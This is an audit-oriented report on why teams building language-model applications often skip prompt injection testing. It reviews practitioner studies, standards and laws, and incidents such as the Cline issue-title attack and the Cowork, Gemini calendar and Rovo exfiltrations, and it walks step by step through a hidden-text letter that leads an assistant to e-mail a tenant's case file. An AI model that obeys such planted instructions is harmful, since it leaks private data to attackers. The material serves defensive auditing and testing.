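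Lee and Kahng interviewed fewer people but give more detail. They recruited seven practitioners and analysed the interviews of five, who worked on products such as banking chatbots and call-centre summaries. Test sets were often lists of examples in a shared document. In one team, three developers spent an hour or two sending the system about 100 queries, and fixed the prompt if the results looked good. Even if the queries had been a random sample, 100 clean results would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 3% on ordinary queries, by the rule of three. Lee and Kahng were looking for shortcomings, because they planned to use the interviews to design their own testing tool. They nevertheless report that some teams gave high priority to tests for harmful output and hired outside vendors when they lacked the expertise.

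*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined the code of 157 popular open-source agent projects as they stood in May 2026. It found conventional tests in 137 projects (87.3%) and tests related to security or safety in 95 (60.5%). Only 8 projects (5.1%) had tests for prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) or similar attacks. Of the projects the researchers judged to need tests with untrusted content, 97.8% had no such tests.

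This is the closest thing to a prevalence figure for missing prompt injection tests. The researchers could see only what developers had put in the public repository, so a company that might have kept its attack tests private to avoid helping attackers would count as having none. The sample also leans towards coding and browser agents, and closed commercial products may differ. On the other hand, the researchers counted any project that had a relevant test, without checking whether the test worked, so the 5.1% may include some projects with very weak tests.

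Hasan and colleagues studied the tests in 39 frameworks for building agents and 439 applications. More than 70% of the testing went to parts that behave predictably, such as tools and workflows. Less than 5% went to the part where the model plans what to do, and prompts appeared in about 1% of the tests. The researchers call this a rational but incomplete response to unpredictable models. A developer can write a reliable test for a date calculator in minutes, but a test of the model's decisions may pass one day and fail the next with no change to the code.

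### Why teams stop at functional tests

A team that derives its test plan from requirements will write an attack test only if the requirements include an attack. The housing authority's list probably came from the staff who answer tenants' questions, and they would naturally describe the service they wanted. One of van der Maden and colleagues' participants avoids this problem by starting with what must not happen. He turns these outcomes into hazards, derives requirements from the hazards and links every test to a requirement. His method would put "the assistant must not act on instructions in an uploaded document" in the housing test plan beside the rent date. A team can therefore fix the problem by adding the missing requirements, without giving up requirements-based testing.

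Accuracy also tends to decide whether a version is ready. A release gate is a condition that a version must meet before it goes live. If the gate is 95% correct answers, the team will spend its last week before launch correcting wrong answers. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed practitioners about 86 agents in live or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams. In the survey, 38% ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. The interviewed teams put quality and correctness ahead of security.

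Fifteen of those 20 teams used no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with expected results) and relied on methods such as user feedback and live comparisons of two versions. Neither method is likely to reveal an attack before it happens. A tenant who gets the wrong rent date may press the thumbs-down button, but an attacker who obtains a neighbour's address won't report it.

Informal checking makes the gap worse because it is fast and leaves few records. A developer changes a line of the prompt, tries a handful of questions and moves on. One practitioner told Lee and Kahng that people could formally review the results only about once a month, so a prompt may change many times between reviews. Another said his team put its safeguards in the prompt so they could respond quickly to new attacks. This is a sensible way to fix known weaknesses, but the team learns of an attack only after someone has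 tried it.

The evidence on ownership is indirect, because none of these studies measured who was responsible for a system's behaviour under attack. Pan and colleagues found that teams treated security as something the design already provided, for example by letting an agent read data but not change it. In the housing authority, the security department might test the network and the login page while the software team tests the answers, and each could reasonably believe that hostile payslips were the other's job. An auditor can check this by asking who has the authority to stop a release if a document takes control of the assistant. If nobody can name that person, unclear ownership is a likely cause of the missing tests.

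### When functional testing is enough

Functional tests deserve most of a team's time on many projects, since most harm to users does not involve an attacker. An assistant that gives 400 tenants the wrong rent date could push some of them into arrears. Dai and colleagues note that many agent failures begin as ordinary software bugs, such as an unsaved session setting or a file operation that returns the wrong result. Even the faulty approval screen in the housing example would have failed a simple functional test in which a tester leaves a message unapproved for eleven minutes and checks whether it goes out.

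Many teams would benefit from more functional testing, too. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied ten widely used agent systems, focusing on the code that handles the model's output. The existing tests ran an average of 44% of the lines in that code, ranging from 5% to 93% across systems. The researchers also planted small faults in the code, and the tests caught 34% of them on average. They then built a tool that writes better tests and used it to find 122 bugs. The systems' developers had confirmed 69 of these when the paper was submitted. Those confirmations are the most convincing part of the result, because the researchers were evaluating their own tool.

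Van der Maden and colleagues defend the "vibe check", an informal judgement of a system's output. They argue that teams need it because output varies and quality is hard to define, and that researchers should help make it more systematic instead of replacing it. This is persuasive for qualities such as tone or humour, where a person notices problems that no score would capture, but less so for attacks, because a developer who tries a few friendly questions will not find out how the system handles an instruction hidden in a payslip.

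For some systems, an auditor should expect only functional testing. Suppose the housing authority has a second tool that rewrites its leaflets in plain English for an officer to edit. The tool reads only documents that staff wrote, has no access to tenants' data, and can't send anything. An attacker would first have to get into the authority's files, and could then do little more than alter a draft. One of van der Maden and colleagues' participants said that "the right evaluation strategy has to be proportional to what is at stake", and a week of red teaming on the leaflet tool would be hard to justify.

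Limited permissions alone do not put a system in this category. Pan and colleagues report that 69% of the agents in their survey retrieve confidential data, and an agent that can only read such data can still reveal it in a reply. The housing assistant reads case files, accepts documents from strangers and sends e-mail, so ordinary test cases are not enough. The leaflet tool would also need adversarial testing if the authority later let it read tenants' letters, because A would then include anything a stranger can write. That testing should happen before the new version goes live.

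## What standards and laws require on adversarial testing

An auditor who finds that nobody tested the housing assistant against attacks needs a criterion to cite, and most of the available ones are weaker than the risk seems to warrant. The EU's AI Act explicitly requires adversarial testing, but only from developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Other documents either recommend it or require testing in general terms, leaving each organisation to decide whether to include attacks.

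### Requirements and recommendations

Standards use "must" or "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a voluntary European standard, uses "shall" because "must" was allowed only in direct quotations. An auditor who searched it for "must" would miss every requirement.

A voluntary standard, even where it uses "shall", binds only organisations that have committed to it, for instance in a contract, a policy or an application for a certificate. A law binds everyone within its scope, but only from the date it starts to apply. Some requirements specify a result, such as a system that withstands attacks, but not how to prove it.

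### A legal duty to attack the model

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole. Developers must evaluate these models using state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model", according to the text reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. The duty has applied to newly released models since August 2025. Because developers must document the testing, a reviewer can ask for the test records as well as the results.

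This is of limited help to the housing authority. The duty falls on the company that developed the model, and the testing has to look for systemic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. The company could test thoroughly for these risks without learning whether text in a payslip can make the assistant e-mail a case file. It could not have tested the authority's setup, because the authority connected the model to the case files and the e-mail system later.

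The authority therefore can't use the company's test report as evidence that anyone attacked the assistant. It should still ask for the report, because the authority's own testers could start from any attacks that worked on the model alone. The Act also allows the company to do the testing itself, as the European Commission's *Recital 114* mentions "internal or independent external testing".

### Documents that recommend adversarial testing

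The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls on organisations to evaluate and document the security of their AI systems. The suggested actions in its companion profile for generative AI include red teaming to test how well a system resists prompt injection. An organisation can use the framework without following this suggestion, so unless it has promised to follow the profile, an auditor could cite the profile only as evidence of accepted practice.

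The AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, gives auditors more detail. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) cover audits of companies that build applications on top of models, as the housing authority did. They list steps for auditing each control, and these steps often go further than the control itself.

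For example, the control on application security testing requires a testing strategy with criteria for accepting new systems and versions, but does not mention attacks. The auditor's steps include confirming that the tests cover prompt injection, data leaks through the model's output, and simulated misuse. Similarly, the control on input validation requires the organisation to check, filter or block adversarial inputs, but only the steps mention red teaming. The auditor should confirm that red teaming takes place periodically and includes attacks in several languages and in media other than text.

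An organisation could object that it met the control as written and that the auditor was enforcing mere guidance. The guidelines partly support this objection, since they offer "procedures and considerations" and leave room for professional judgement. The auditor has the better argument on input validation, because that control refers to adversarial patterns and an organisation that has never attacked its own filter can't show that the filter stops them. The auditor's case is weaker on the testing control, because its wording could apply equally well to software that doesn't use AI.

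The guidelines also suggest what evidence to request, including threat models and logs of adversarial tests. The housing authority's functional test file contains neither.

The Australian government's technical standard for AI also recommends adversarial testing. The statement containing this recommendation also contains requirements, so it is discussed in more detail below.

### Documents that require testing but do not name attacks

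ETSI's baseline comes closest to requiring adversarial testing, though it doesn't use the term. It requires developers and deployers to design and build AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks. Developers must also test everything they release as part of a security assessment, and deployers must test a system before putting it into use. The housing authority would have both sets of duties because it built the application and runs it. The baseline also recommends, but does not require, that the housing authority use independent security testers.

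An auditor can combine these provisions. The authority has to make the assistant withstand attacks, and a security test without any attacks can't show that it does. Scanning the authority's servers for weaknesses may count as a security assessment and satisfy the provisions on testing, but it gives no evidence of how the assistant handles a hostile payslip. The auditor should report this lack of evidence, not that the authority "failed to carry out the required red teaming", because no provision requires red teaming.

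ETSI also requires organisations to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use, so the authority can't rely only on figures from the model's developer. Organisations must also give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and assess the risks of those permissions. An auditor could use this requirement to ask why an assistant that answers questions about rent can e-mail any address.

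The AI Act's rule for high-risk systems also requires a result. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must be resilient against attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter "their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. A hidden instruction in a payslip fits that description. Article 15 does not mention testing, but Article 9 requires developers to test high-risk systems for compliance with such requirements. *Article 15*, a guide to the provision by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists robustness test reports among the evidence of compliance. It describes tests under difficult or imperfect conditions, which could mean either blurred payslips or forged ones.

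An auditor can't yet report a breach of Article 15. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that developers need were late. The trade association Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new application dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The housing assistant might not count as high-risk if it only answers questions, but it probably would if it helped decide who qualifies for housing assistance.

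The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 (2025) requires US federal agencies to test high-impact AI before deployment, in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. An auditor could argue that this includes testing against attackers, but the wording is so general that it would be hard to refute an agency's argument that it only had to test the use it expected. The requirement also depends on whether the agency itself classifies the AI as high-impact, as with VA's chat tools.

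The standards behind the common certificates and reports are just as general, and none of the three described here mentions prompt injection. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 includes a control for organisations to define and document how they will verify and validate their AI systems, and by what criteria. ISO/IEC 27001 has a control on security testing during development. The criteria for SOC 2 reports require a company to evaluate whether its controls work, and mention penetration testing as one way to do so.

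General requirements for security testing in SOC 2 and ISO 27001 can cover prompt injection without naming it, if the organisation has identified it as a risk. The master's thesis *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems* (Jannawar, 2026) goes too far in concluding that the two standards "provide no coverage" of prompt injection. But Jannawar is right to worry, since a company could obtain a SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certificate without ever testing for it. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines address this by telling auditors who receive a SOC 2 or ISO 27001 report to check whether AI-specific risks were in scope.

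The table sorts the documents by how firmly they demand adversarial testing.

| Adversarial testing | Document and edition | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Named and required | EU AI Act, Article 55 (2024) | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Named and recommended | Australian AI technical standard, Version 1 (2025) | Government agencies that adopt it |
| Named and recommended | NIST generative AI profile (2024) | Nobody, unless they commit to it |
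| Named in the auditor's steps for application security | AI Controls Matrix, version 1.1 guidelines (2026) | Organisations that adopt it |
| Not named, but systems must withstand attacks | ETSI EN 304 223 (December 2025) | Organisations that adopt it |
| Not named, but systems must resist attacks | EU AI Act, Article 15 (2024, dates changed in 2026) | Developers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
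| Not named, testing required | M-25-21 (2025) | US federal agencies with high-impact AI |
| Not named, documented checks required | ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Organisations that seek certification |
| Not named, security testing required | ISO/IEC 27001 (2022) | Organisations that seek certification |
| Not named, evaluation of controls required | SOC 2 (2017 criteria) | Companies that commission a report |
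| Not named, evaluation recommended | NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 (2023) | Nobody, unless they commit to it |

### A list of risks is not a requirement

Security teams often cite the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranking of the most serious risks to software built on language models. OWASP is a community organisation known for such lists, and the latest edition of this one is the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Its publishers describe it as a guide. It appears in none of the three groups because nobody can comply with a ranking, so "The authority did not meet the OWASP Top 10" would not be a valid finding.

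The list can still strengthen a finding that rests on another criterion. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection remains in first place, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency (giving an AI system more power to act than it needs). An auditor can use this ranking to explain why a missing test matters and to challenge the defence that prompt injection was too obscure for the authority to have considered.

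The ranking has a broader basis than before because contributors compared expert opinion with thousands of real incidents, according to the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026). One supporter, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, thinks expert opinion matches the incidents most clearly on excessive agency. First place for prompt injection may therefore depend more on expert judgement than third place for excessive agency does. The ranking doesn't show how many organisations test for either risk.

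An organisation can turn the OWASP list into a criterion by adopting it. If the housing authority's security policy requires a test for every risk on the list before launch, a missing prompt injection test breaches the policy. The policy should name the edition, because the numbering can change between editions. Improper output handling, for instance, was number five in the 2025 list and is number ten in the 2026 list, so a reader with the wrong edition could misread a test report that refers to risks only by number.

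### How one verb changes a finding in Australia

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) applies to systems that an agency builds or buys. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Introduction*, an agency must satisfy every "required" criterion to meet the standard and should implement the "recommended" ones. Notes under each criterion are guidance and are not mandatory unless the standard specifies otherwise.

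Suppose the housing authority is an Australian agency that has adopted the standard. The table applies the four criteria in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 28*, on safety, robustness and reliability, to invented test records.

| Criterion | Verb | What the authority did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101: Test computational performance | Must | Simulated 5,000 tenants at once | Met |
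| 102: Test safety measures with negative tests, failure tests and fault injection | Must | Uploaded damaged files, but never cut the connection to the case files | Breach |
| 103: Test reliability over an extended period, with edge cases and extreme conditions | Must | Ran the assistant at peak load for a week, with unusual tenancies | Met |
| 104: Carry out adversarial testing (red teaming) | Should | Nothing | Observation |

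Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose to see how a system copes. The authority skipped it, so the auditor can report a breach of criterion 102. The authority also skipped red teaming, but criterion 104 is only a recommendation, so the auditor can report no more than an observation, which is a suggestion for improvement. The authority must correct the breach before it can claim to meet the standard, but it doesn't have to act on the observation. An inadequate apology message during a database outage could therefore get more attention than a flaw that lets the assistant send case files to strangers.

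However, the authority still has to explain why it didn't follow a "should" recommendation. The auditor can ask who decided against red teaming and why. The authority could easily justify that decision for the leaflet tool, but not for the assistant. If the authority's risk assessment names a red-team exercise as the safeguard against hostile documents, and the exercise never took place, the auditor can also report that the authority breached its own commitment.

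An auditor looking for a stricter criterion could cite the notes to criterion 102, but they are a weak basis for finding a breach. Although they mention "incorrect or harmful inputs", which could describe a payslip with a hidden instruction, notes are only guidance, and the standard puts attempts to break security under criterion 104.

Criterion 107 of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 29* requires agencies to carry out vulnerability testing to identify "well-known vulnerabilities", and the note extends this to the entire AI system. Prompt injection is at the top of the OWASP list, so it is surely well known. On this reading, a missing prompt injection test is a breach, even though a missing red team is not. An audited agency could reply that vulnerability testing usually means scanning software for catalogued flaws, and that prompt injection is a method of attack such a scan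 would not find. The wording allows either reading, so the auditor would be wise to ask the Digital Transformation Agency before issuing the finding.

Even on the stricter reading, a fixed list of known attacks would probably satisfy criterion 107, but withstanding those attacks may prove little. Jannawar tested a hardened system that withstood all 279 prompts in an attack library but gave way within three to five rounds to a program that rewrote its prompts based on the system's replies. Jannawar built both the system and the program, so the result shows only that this can happen, not how often.

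The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 26* suggests, in the notes to a required criterion, a degree of independence between testers and developers. An auditor could not treat every in-house red team as a breach on the basis of that suggestion.

The drafters could have made red teaming compulsory only for systems that read text from outsiders and can reveal data or take actions. One argument for leaving it as a recommendation is that the standard covers a very wide range of systems, and many, like the leaflet tool, would gain little from it. But the standard also requires every system to undergo stress testing over an extended period, which is also expensive and sometimes of little use. The agency has since added guidance on AI agents. Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* describes this guidance as best practice and reports that the existing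 requirements still apply, so red teaming appears to remain a recommendation even for systems that act on their own.

### What a certificate shows about behaviour under attack

*Certified Compliant, Demonstrably Vulnerable* (Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that passes its security review. The vendor has the right certificates, and the assistant answers a few test questions well. Weeks later, in a casual conversation, an employee gets it to reveal its entire system prompt, the hidden instructions that govern its behaviour. Singh's listed credentials include lead auditor for ISO/IEC 42001, which suggests familiarity with certification.

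An auditor who certifies a management system examines policies, responsibilities and records rather than the assistant's resistance to attack. Two companies could therefore hold the same certificate even if a payslip containing malicious instructions always takes control of one company's assistant and never affects the other's.

Defenders of certification can reply that a management-system standard was never meant to certify a product. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lasts three years and may cover many systems. In that time a team may rewrite an assistant's prompt many times and replace the underlying model, so a certificate of this kind cannot show how a particular version behaves.

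This reply is right about the standard, but it doesn't excuse a supplier who presents the certificate as proof that a product is secure, or a buyer who accepts that claim. Supply Ontario's evaluators made a similar mistake when they credited bidders for SOC 2 reports without checking whether the reports covered any AI risks.

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 can lead to adversarial testing, because the standard requires an organisation to assess the risks of its AI and decide how to treat them. If the organisation lists prompt injection as a risk and chooses testing as the treatment, the certification auditor can ask for the test and report a nonconformity if it wasn't done. But an organisation that has never thought of prompt injection won't have listed it. The auditor then has to know enough about language models to notice the omission, and has to pick the affected system from among all those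 the certificate covers.

A buyer who receives a certificate should ask which systems it covers, whether the risk assessment includes prompt injection, and when someone last tested the product by attacking it. The answer to the last question should include the version tested and the results.

Certification against a security baseline for AI systems would come closer to what buyers want. ETSI refers readers to a companion specification, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating AI systems against its baseline. But the baseline only recommends independent testers, so a favourable assessment might still rest largely on the developer's own tests.

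Without waiting for a stricter standard, the housing authority could require in its own release policy that testers try to take control of each version of the assistant through messages and uploaded documents before it goes live. The policy could also require testers to keep the prompts, the responses and a record of the assistant's actions. An auditor could then report a skipped test as a breach, even if the national standard only recommends testing.

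## Why prompt injection tests are often missing

Weak criteria explain part of the gap, since a team can skip a prompt injection test if no rule requires one. But the risk is well known. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of prompt injection attacks, notes that it has topped the OWASP list in every edition since 2023. Most of the other reasons concern how the attack works and how little it resembles the flaws that security teams usually look for.

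### How text in a document becomes an instruction

When a tenant uploads a letter and asks the housing assistant whether it affects her rent, the application puts everything the model needs for its reply into one long text. The table shows the main parts of that text and how much authority each should have. The levels follow Damianakis and Psounis, who summarised them from model companies' documents and point out that they are not a standard.

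| Part of the text | Who wrote it | Authority to instruct the model |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The authority's software team | High |
| Question | The tenant | Medium |
| Uploaded letter | Possibly a stranger | None |
| Tool results, such as a case file | Staff, tenants or outsiders | None |

Nothing enforces these levels, because the model receives the whole text as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates which token is likely to come next. The software team can put labels around the letter and use the system prompt to warn the model not to obey it, but the labels and the warning are only more text in the same sequence. Training can make a model less likely to follow a planted instruction, but can't guarantee that it never will.

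Many products' system prompts don't warn the model against following injected instructions. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) collected 407 system prompts from 62 companies. In a subset of 95 prompts that covered every company, it found wording meant to resist injection for 35 of the companies. In most cases this was only an order to keep the system prompt secret, which would not stop the model from following instructions in a letter. Seven companies combined three or more techniques. The counts are rough because most of the prompts had leaked and may be incomplete, and the search used simple word patterns.

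An indirect injection takes longer to set up than a direct one, and the person who delivers it may be the victim.

1. A stranger posing as a benefits adviser sends the tenant a letter to pass on to the authority. The letter contains an instruction, in white type, to send her case file to his e-mail address.
2. The tenant, who can't see the instruction, uploads the letter and asks her question.
3. The application extracts the text of the letter, including the white type, and adds it to the system prompt and the question.
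4. The model generates a request to look up her case file. The application allows this because she has logged in.
5. The application adds the case file to the text, and the model generates a request to e-mail it to the stranger.
6. The message reaches the approval screen. If the housing officer approves it unread, the file goes out.

The tenant may still get a good answer about her rent. The application looked up a file and sent an e-mail, as its developers intended, but it did so for the wrong person. The stranger did not break into a server, steal a password or find a mistake in the code.

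### Why the cure for SQL injection does not work here

The name "prompt injection" suggests a comparison with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programs use the language SQL to give commands to databases. A badly written website might insert whatever a visitor types in a search box straight into an SQL command, so a visitor who types a piece of SQL can make the database reveal or delete its records. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, in which they send the database a command with a blank in it and send the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. The database then never treats that text as part of the command.

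David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in the agency's article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that language models have no equivalent of parameterised queries. These queries prevent SQL injection because a database handles commands and data differently. A language model only predicts the next token, so there is no built-in difference for a programmer to enforce. He therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

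David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its powers for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix this flaw, but he argues that a language model will always remain open to such tricks. An organisation should therefore limit what a tricked model could do, and if it can't accept the remaining risk, it should consider not using a language model for that job.

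Good design can block particular attacks completely, but it leaves the underlying flaw in place. If the housing assistant could not send e-mail after reading an uploaded document, the stranger's letter could not get the case file out by e-mail, whatever the model did. David C recommends limits of this kind. But the same letter could still make the assistant give the tenant a false answer.

This difference makes testing more important. A reviewer can check a website for SQL injection by reading the code and confirming that every query is parameterised. Reading the housing assistant's code would show which actions a hostile letter might trigger, but somebody would have to test the model to find out whether it would follow the letter's instructions.

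Organisations can neglect a well-known attack for years even when a reliable defence exists, so the lack of one for prompt injection can't be the whole reason tests are missing. According to David C, SQL injection was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when few of the websites at risk had dealt with it.

### The supplier's tests and the deployer's

The housing authority may naturally assume that the company behind its model has already tested for prompt injection, since model companies do train their models to resist it. The evidence that deployers rely on this assumption is indirect. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found that only 15% of UK businesses review the cyber risks from their immediate suppliers, though 48% of large businesses do. These figures cover suppliers of every kind, and the survey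 did not ask whether anyone had relied on a supplier's AI tests.

Some deployers do not make this assumption. Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a retailer that had hired an outside company to build a chatbot connected to its customer records. The retailer brought in Kroll, which sells security testing, to check the chatbot before launch.

Even a supplier that tests thoroughly can't test an application it has never seen. This is the best-supported of all the causes because it follows from the nature of the attack. Damianakis and Psounis distinguish a jailbreak, which attacks the model's own safety training, from an injection, which overrides the instructions of an application or its user. The supplier can look for jailbreaks in the model alone and try injections against sample applications, but it can't test injections against the housing authority's instructions because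 it doesn't have them. The table shows how the testing is divided.

| What needs testing | The model's supplier | The housing authority |
|---|---|---|
| How readily the model obeys text planted in documents | Can test this on sample applications | Should ask for the results |
| The assistant's system prompt | Has not seen it | Has to test it |
| Text extraction from letters and payslips | Has no access | Has to test it |
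| Case-file and e-mail tools | Has no access | Has to test them |
| A new version of the model | Can test the model alone | Has to test the assistant again |

A strong model does not make an application safe, even when the same company develops both. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* describes an attack on Cowork, an Anthropic application that works with files on a user's computer. Two days after Cowork's release, the security firm PromptArmor showed that hidden text in a document could make it send a user's file to an attacker's account. The attack worked on both Anthropic's weakest model and Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable. Cowork sent the file through one of Anthropic's internet addresses, which the application's restrictions allowed.

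A missing test was probably not the main problem in that case. PromptArmor, which has a commercial interest in AI vendors' security problems, says that another researcher had already reported the underlying weakness in Anthropic's chat product and that Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. An auditor should therefore ask both whether a supplier ran the tests and what it did about the results.

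### Tests and scanners that miss the model

The housing authority may have paid for a penetration test and believe it covered the assistant. A conventional test would cover the web server, the login page and the interfaces between programs. The testers might find that an outsider can reach the case files without a password, but they would have no reason to upload a letter with a hidden instruction unless the contract included the model's behaviour.

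A penetration test can leave out the model, as the Australian tax office's did when it covered the platform but not the models running on it. There is no good count of how often this happens. David C reports that many security professionals experienced in web applications misunderstand prompt injection, but this is an impression from conversations. TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls, report finds* covers a survey for the security company Check Point in which only 22% of respondents rated their web application firewalls, which filter out malicious web traffic, effective against prompt injection. Most respondents therefore didn't trust a conventional tool to stop the attack, which suggests that ignorance is not the only reason tests are missing. Some may know about the gap but lack the money or skills to test for it.

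An auditor can check whether a penetration test covered the model by reading the scope section of the report. If it lists web addresses and servers but no prompts, documents or tool actions, the test probably left the model out. The conventional test is still necessary. Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, found ordinary flaws such as SQL injection among the common weaknesses of applications built on language models, according to Information Security Buzz (2025).

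Code scanners have a similar limitation. They search for patterns known to be dangerous, such as a database command built from a visitor's text. In the housing assistant, the code that adds an uploaded letter to the prompt works as intended. A scanner could flag that a stranger's text reaches a model with access to e-mail, but it could not determine whether the model would follow instructions in that text.

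Scanners that check prompts can also mislead. Patsakis and colleagues ran one, PromptLint, on all 407 prompts in their collection. It flagged possible secrets in four, but the researchers found only instructions about handling passwords and keys, not actual secrets. The tool also gave low security scores to prompts that quoted attacks to warn the model about them, so a team that relied on the score might delete a useful warning.

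This evidence shows that scanners can't replace an injection test, but not how many teams skip the test because they have a scanner. In a Kroll survey, one barrier to spending more on AI security was the belief that current measures are sufficient, but Kroll would benefit if companies stopped believing this.

### Results that vary from run to run

Even a team that wants to test for prompt injection may not know how to report the result, because a model's output varies between runs and the same planted instruction can fail in one run and succeed in the next. Damianakis and Psounis therefore define the attacker's aim as finding the text with the highest probability of success, much like the worst case, w, in the earlier comparison with functional testing.

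No team can try every possible text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^250 different texts of 50 tokens. Most attempts also fail. Damianakis and Psounis report that only about 2% of the distinct attacks submitted to two public competitions achieved their goal. If a developer tried ten attacks on the housing assistant, each with an independent 2% chance of success, there would be a 0.98^10, or about 82%, chance that all ten would fail, and she could easily conclude that the assistant was safe. The true rate for the assistant could be much higher or lower, since it depends on the attackers and the defences.

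A result such as "3 of 50 attempts succeeded" is also hard to record in a release report that accepts only pass or fail. If one successful attack counts as a failure, the assistant may never pass. If the team counts 3 out of 50 as a pass, it accepts that an attacker may get through by trying again. A manager may prefer not to order a test that forces this choice.

The evidence for this cause is reasonable, but most of it comes from other kinds of testing. The cause fits the finding by Hasan and colleagues that developers of AI agents mostly test the predictable parts. Cobalt's customers had fixed only 21% of the serious flaws that its testers found in language-model applications, the lowest rate for any type of system it tested. This is consistent with teams avoiding tests that find flaws they can't fix, but Cobalt's figures don't show that anyone skipped a test for this reason.

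### An internal tool that strangers could write to

Staff may see no need to attack a tool that only colleagues use. But the risk of prompt injection depends on who writes the text the tool reads. If the housing authority used a language model to sort incoming e-mail, anyone who knew the authority's e-mail address could send the model instructions, even though no tenant would see the tool.

The software company Cline, whose main product is an AI coding assistant, had a tool like this. Users report problems with the assistant by opening "issues" on GitHub, a website where developers share and manage code. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company's own account, explains how an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program was published.

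On 21 December 2025, Cline added an automated workflow in which the model Claude analysed each new issue and could run commands on the computer that processed it. Any GitHub user could open an issue, so an outsider could put an instruction in the title and have Claude carry it out. Rizwan described this as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", which means the ability to run commands.

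The workflow shared a cache, a store of temporary files, with the one that published new versions of Cline every night. An attacker who controlled the first workflow could plant files in the cache, wait for the nightly workflow to load them, and steal the credentials Cline used to publish its software. Yet the first workflow's permissions looked modest, because it could read Cline's code but not change it.

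Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing until he published his findings on 9 February, then removed the workflow within 30 minutes. It also tried to cancel the exposed credentials but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February, someone used the still-active credential to publish a version that installed an extra program, OpenClaw, on users' computers. Cline replaced that version about eight hours later. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads.

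The damage was small because OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but the attacker could have chosen something far worse. Rizwan reports that nobody accessed users' data. Rizwan also explains how an attacker could have used the workflow to reach the credentials, but does not show the text the attacker used. LWN cites a more definite claim from another blog that the attacker got the credential by planting an instruction in an issue title.

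Rizwan also does not say whether Cline had tested the workflow against injection before switching it on, but the case shows that a test was feasible. According to a note in the AI Incident Database, Khan confirmed the weakness on a copy of Cline's repository without attacking the real one. Cline's staff could have done the same in December. They would also have had to follow the attack beyond the model's first command, since the most valuable target was in another workflow.

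Text from an established company isn't necessarily safe for an internal tool either. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud had sent AI agents prompts to obtain local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company described this as a measure against abuse and said it would stop. A team that had tested its agent only against documents from unfamiliar sources would not have covered this case.

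### A new feature in approved software

An organisation may also acquire an untested language model without starting an AI project. The housing authority might have approved its calendar software years before the vendor added an assistant that reads invitations. If the authority reviews only new purchases, nobody will examine the assistant.

The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes such a feature. Researchers at Miggo Security put an instruction in the description of a calendar invitation. When the recipient later asked Gemini, Google's assistant, an innocent question about her schedule, Gemini wrote a summary of her private meetings into a new calendar event. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could read that event. The flaw has since been fixed.

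PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reports a similar weakness in the assistant built into Atlassian's workplace software. A planted instruction could make the assistant leak work tickets and internal documents. Organisations can restrict its web searches, but a customer that relied on this setting would still have been exposed.

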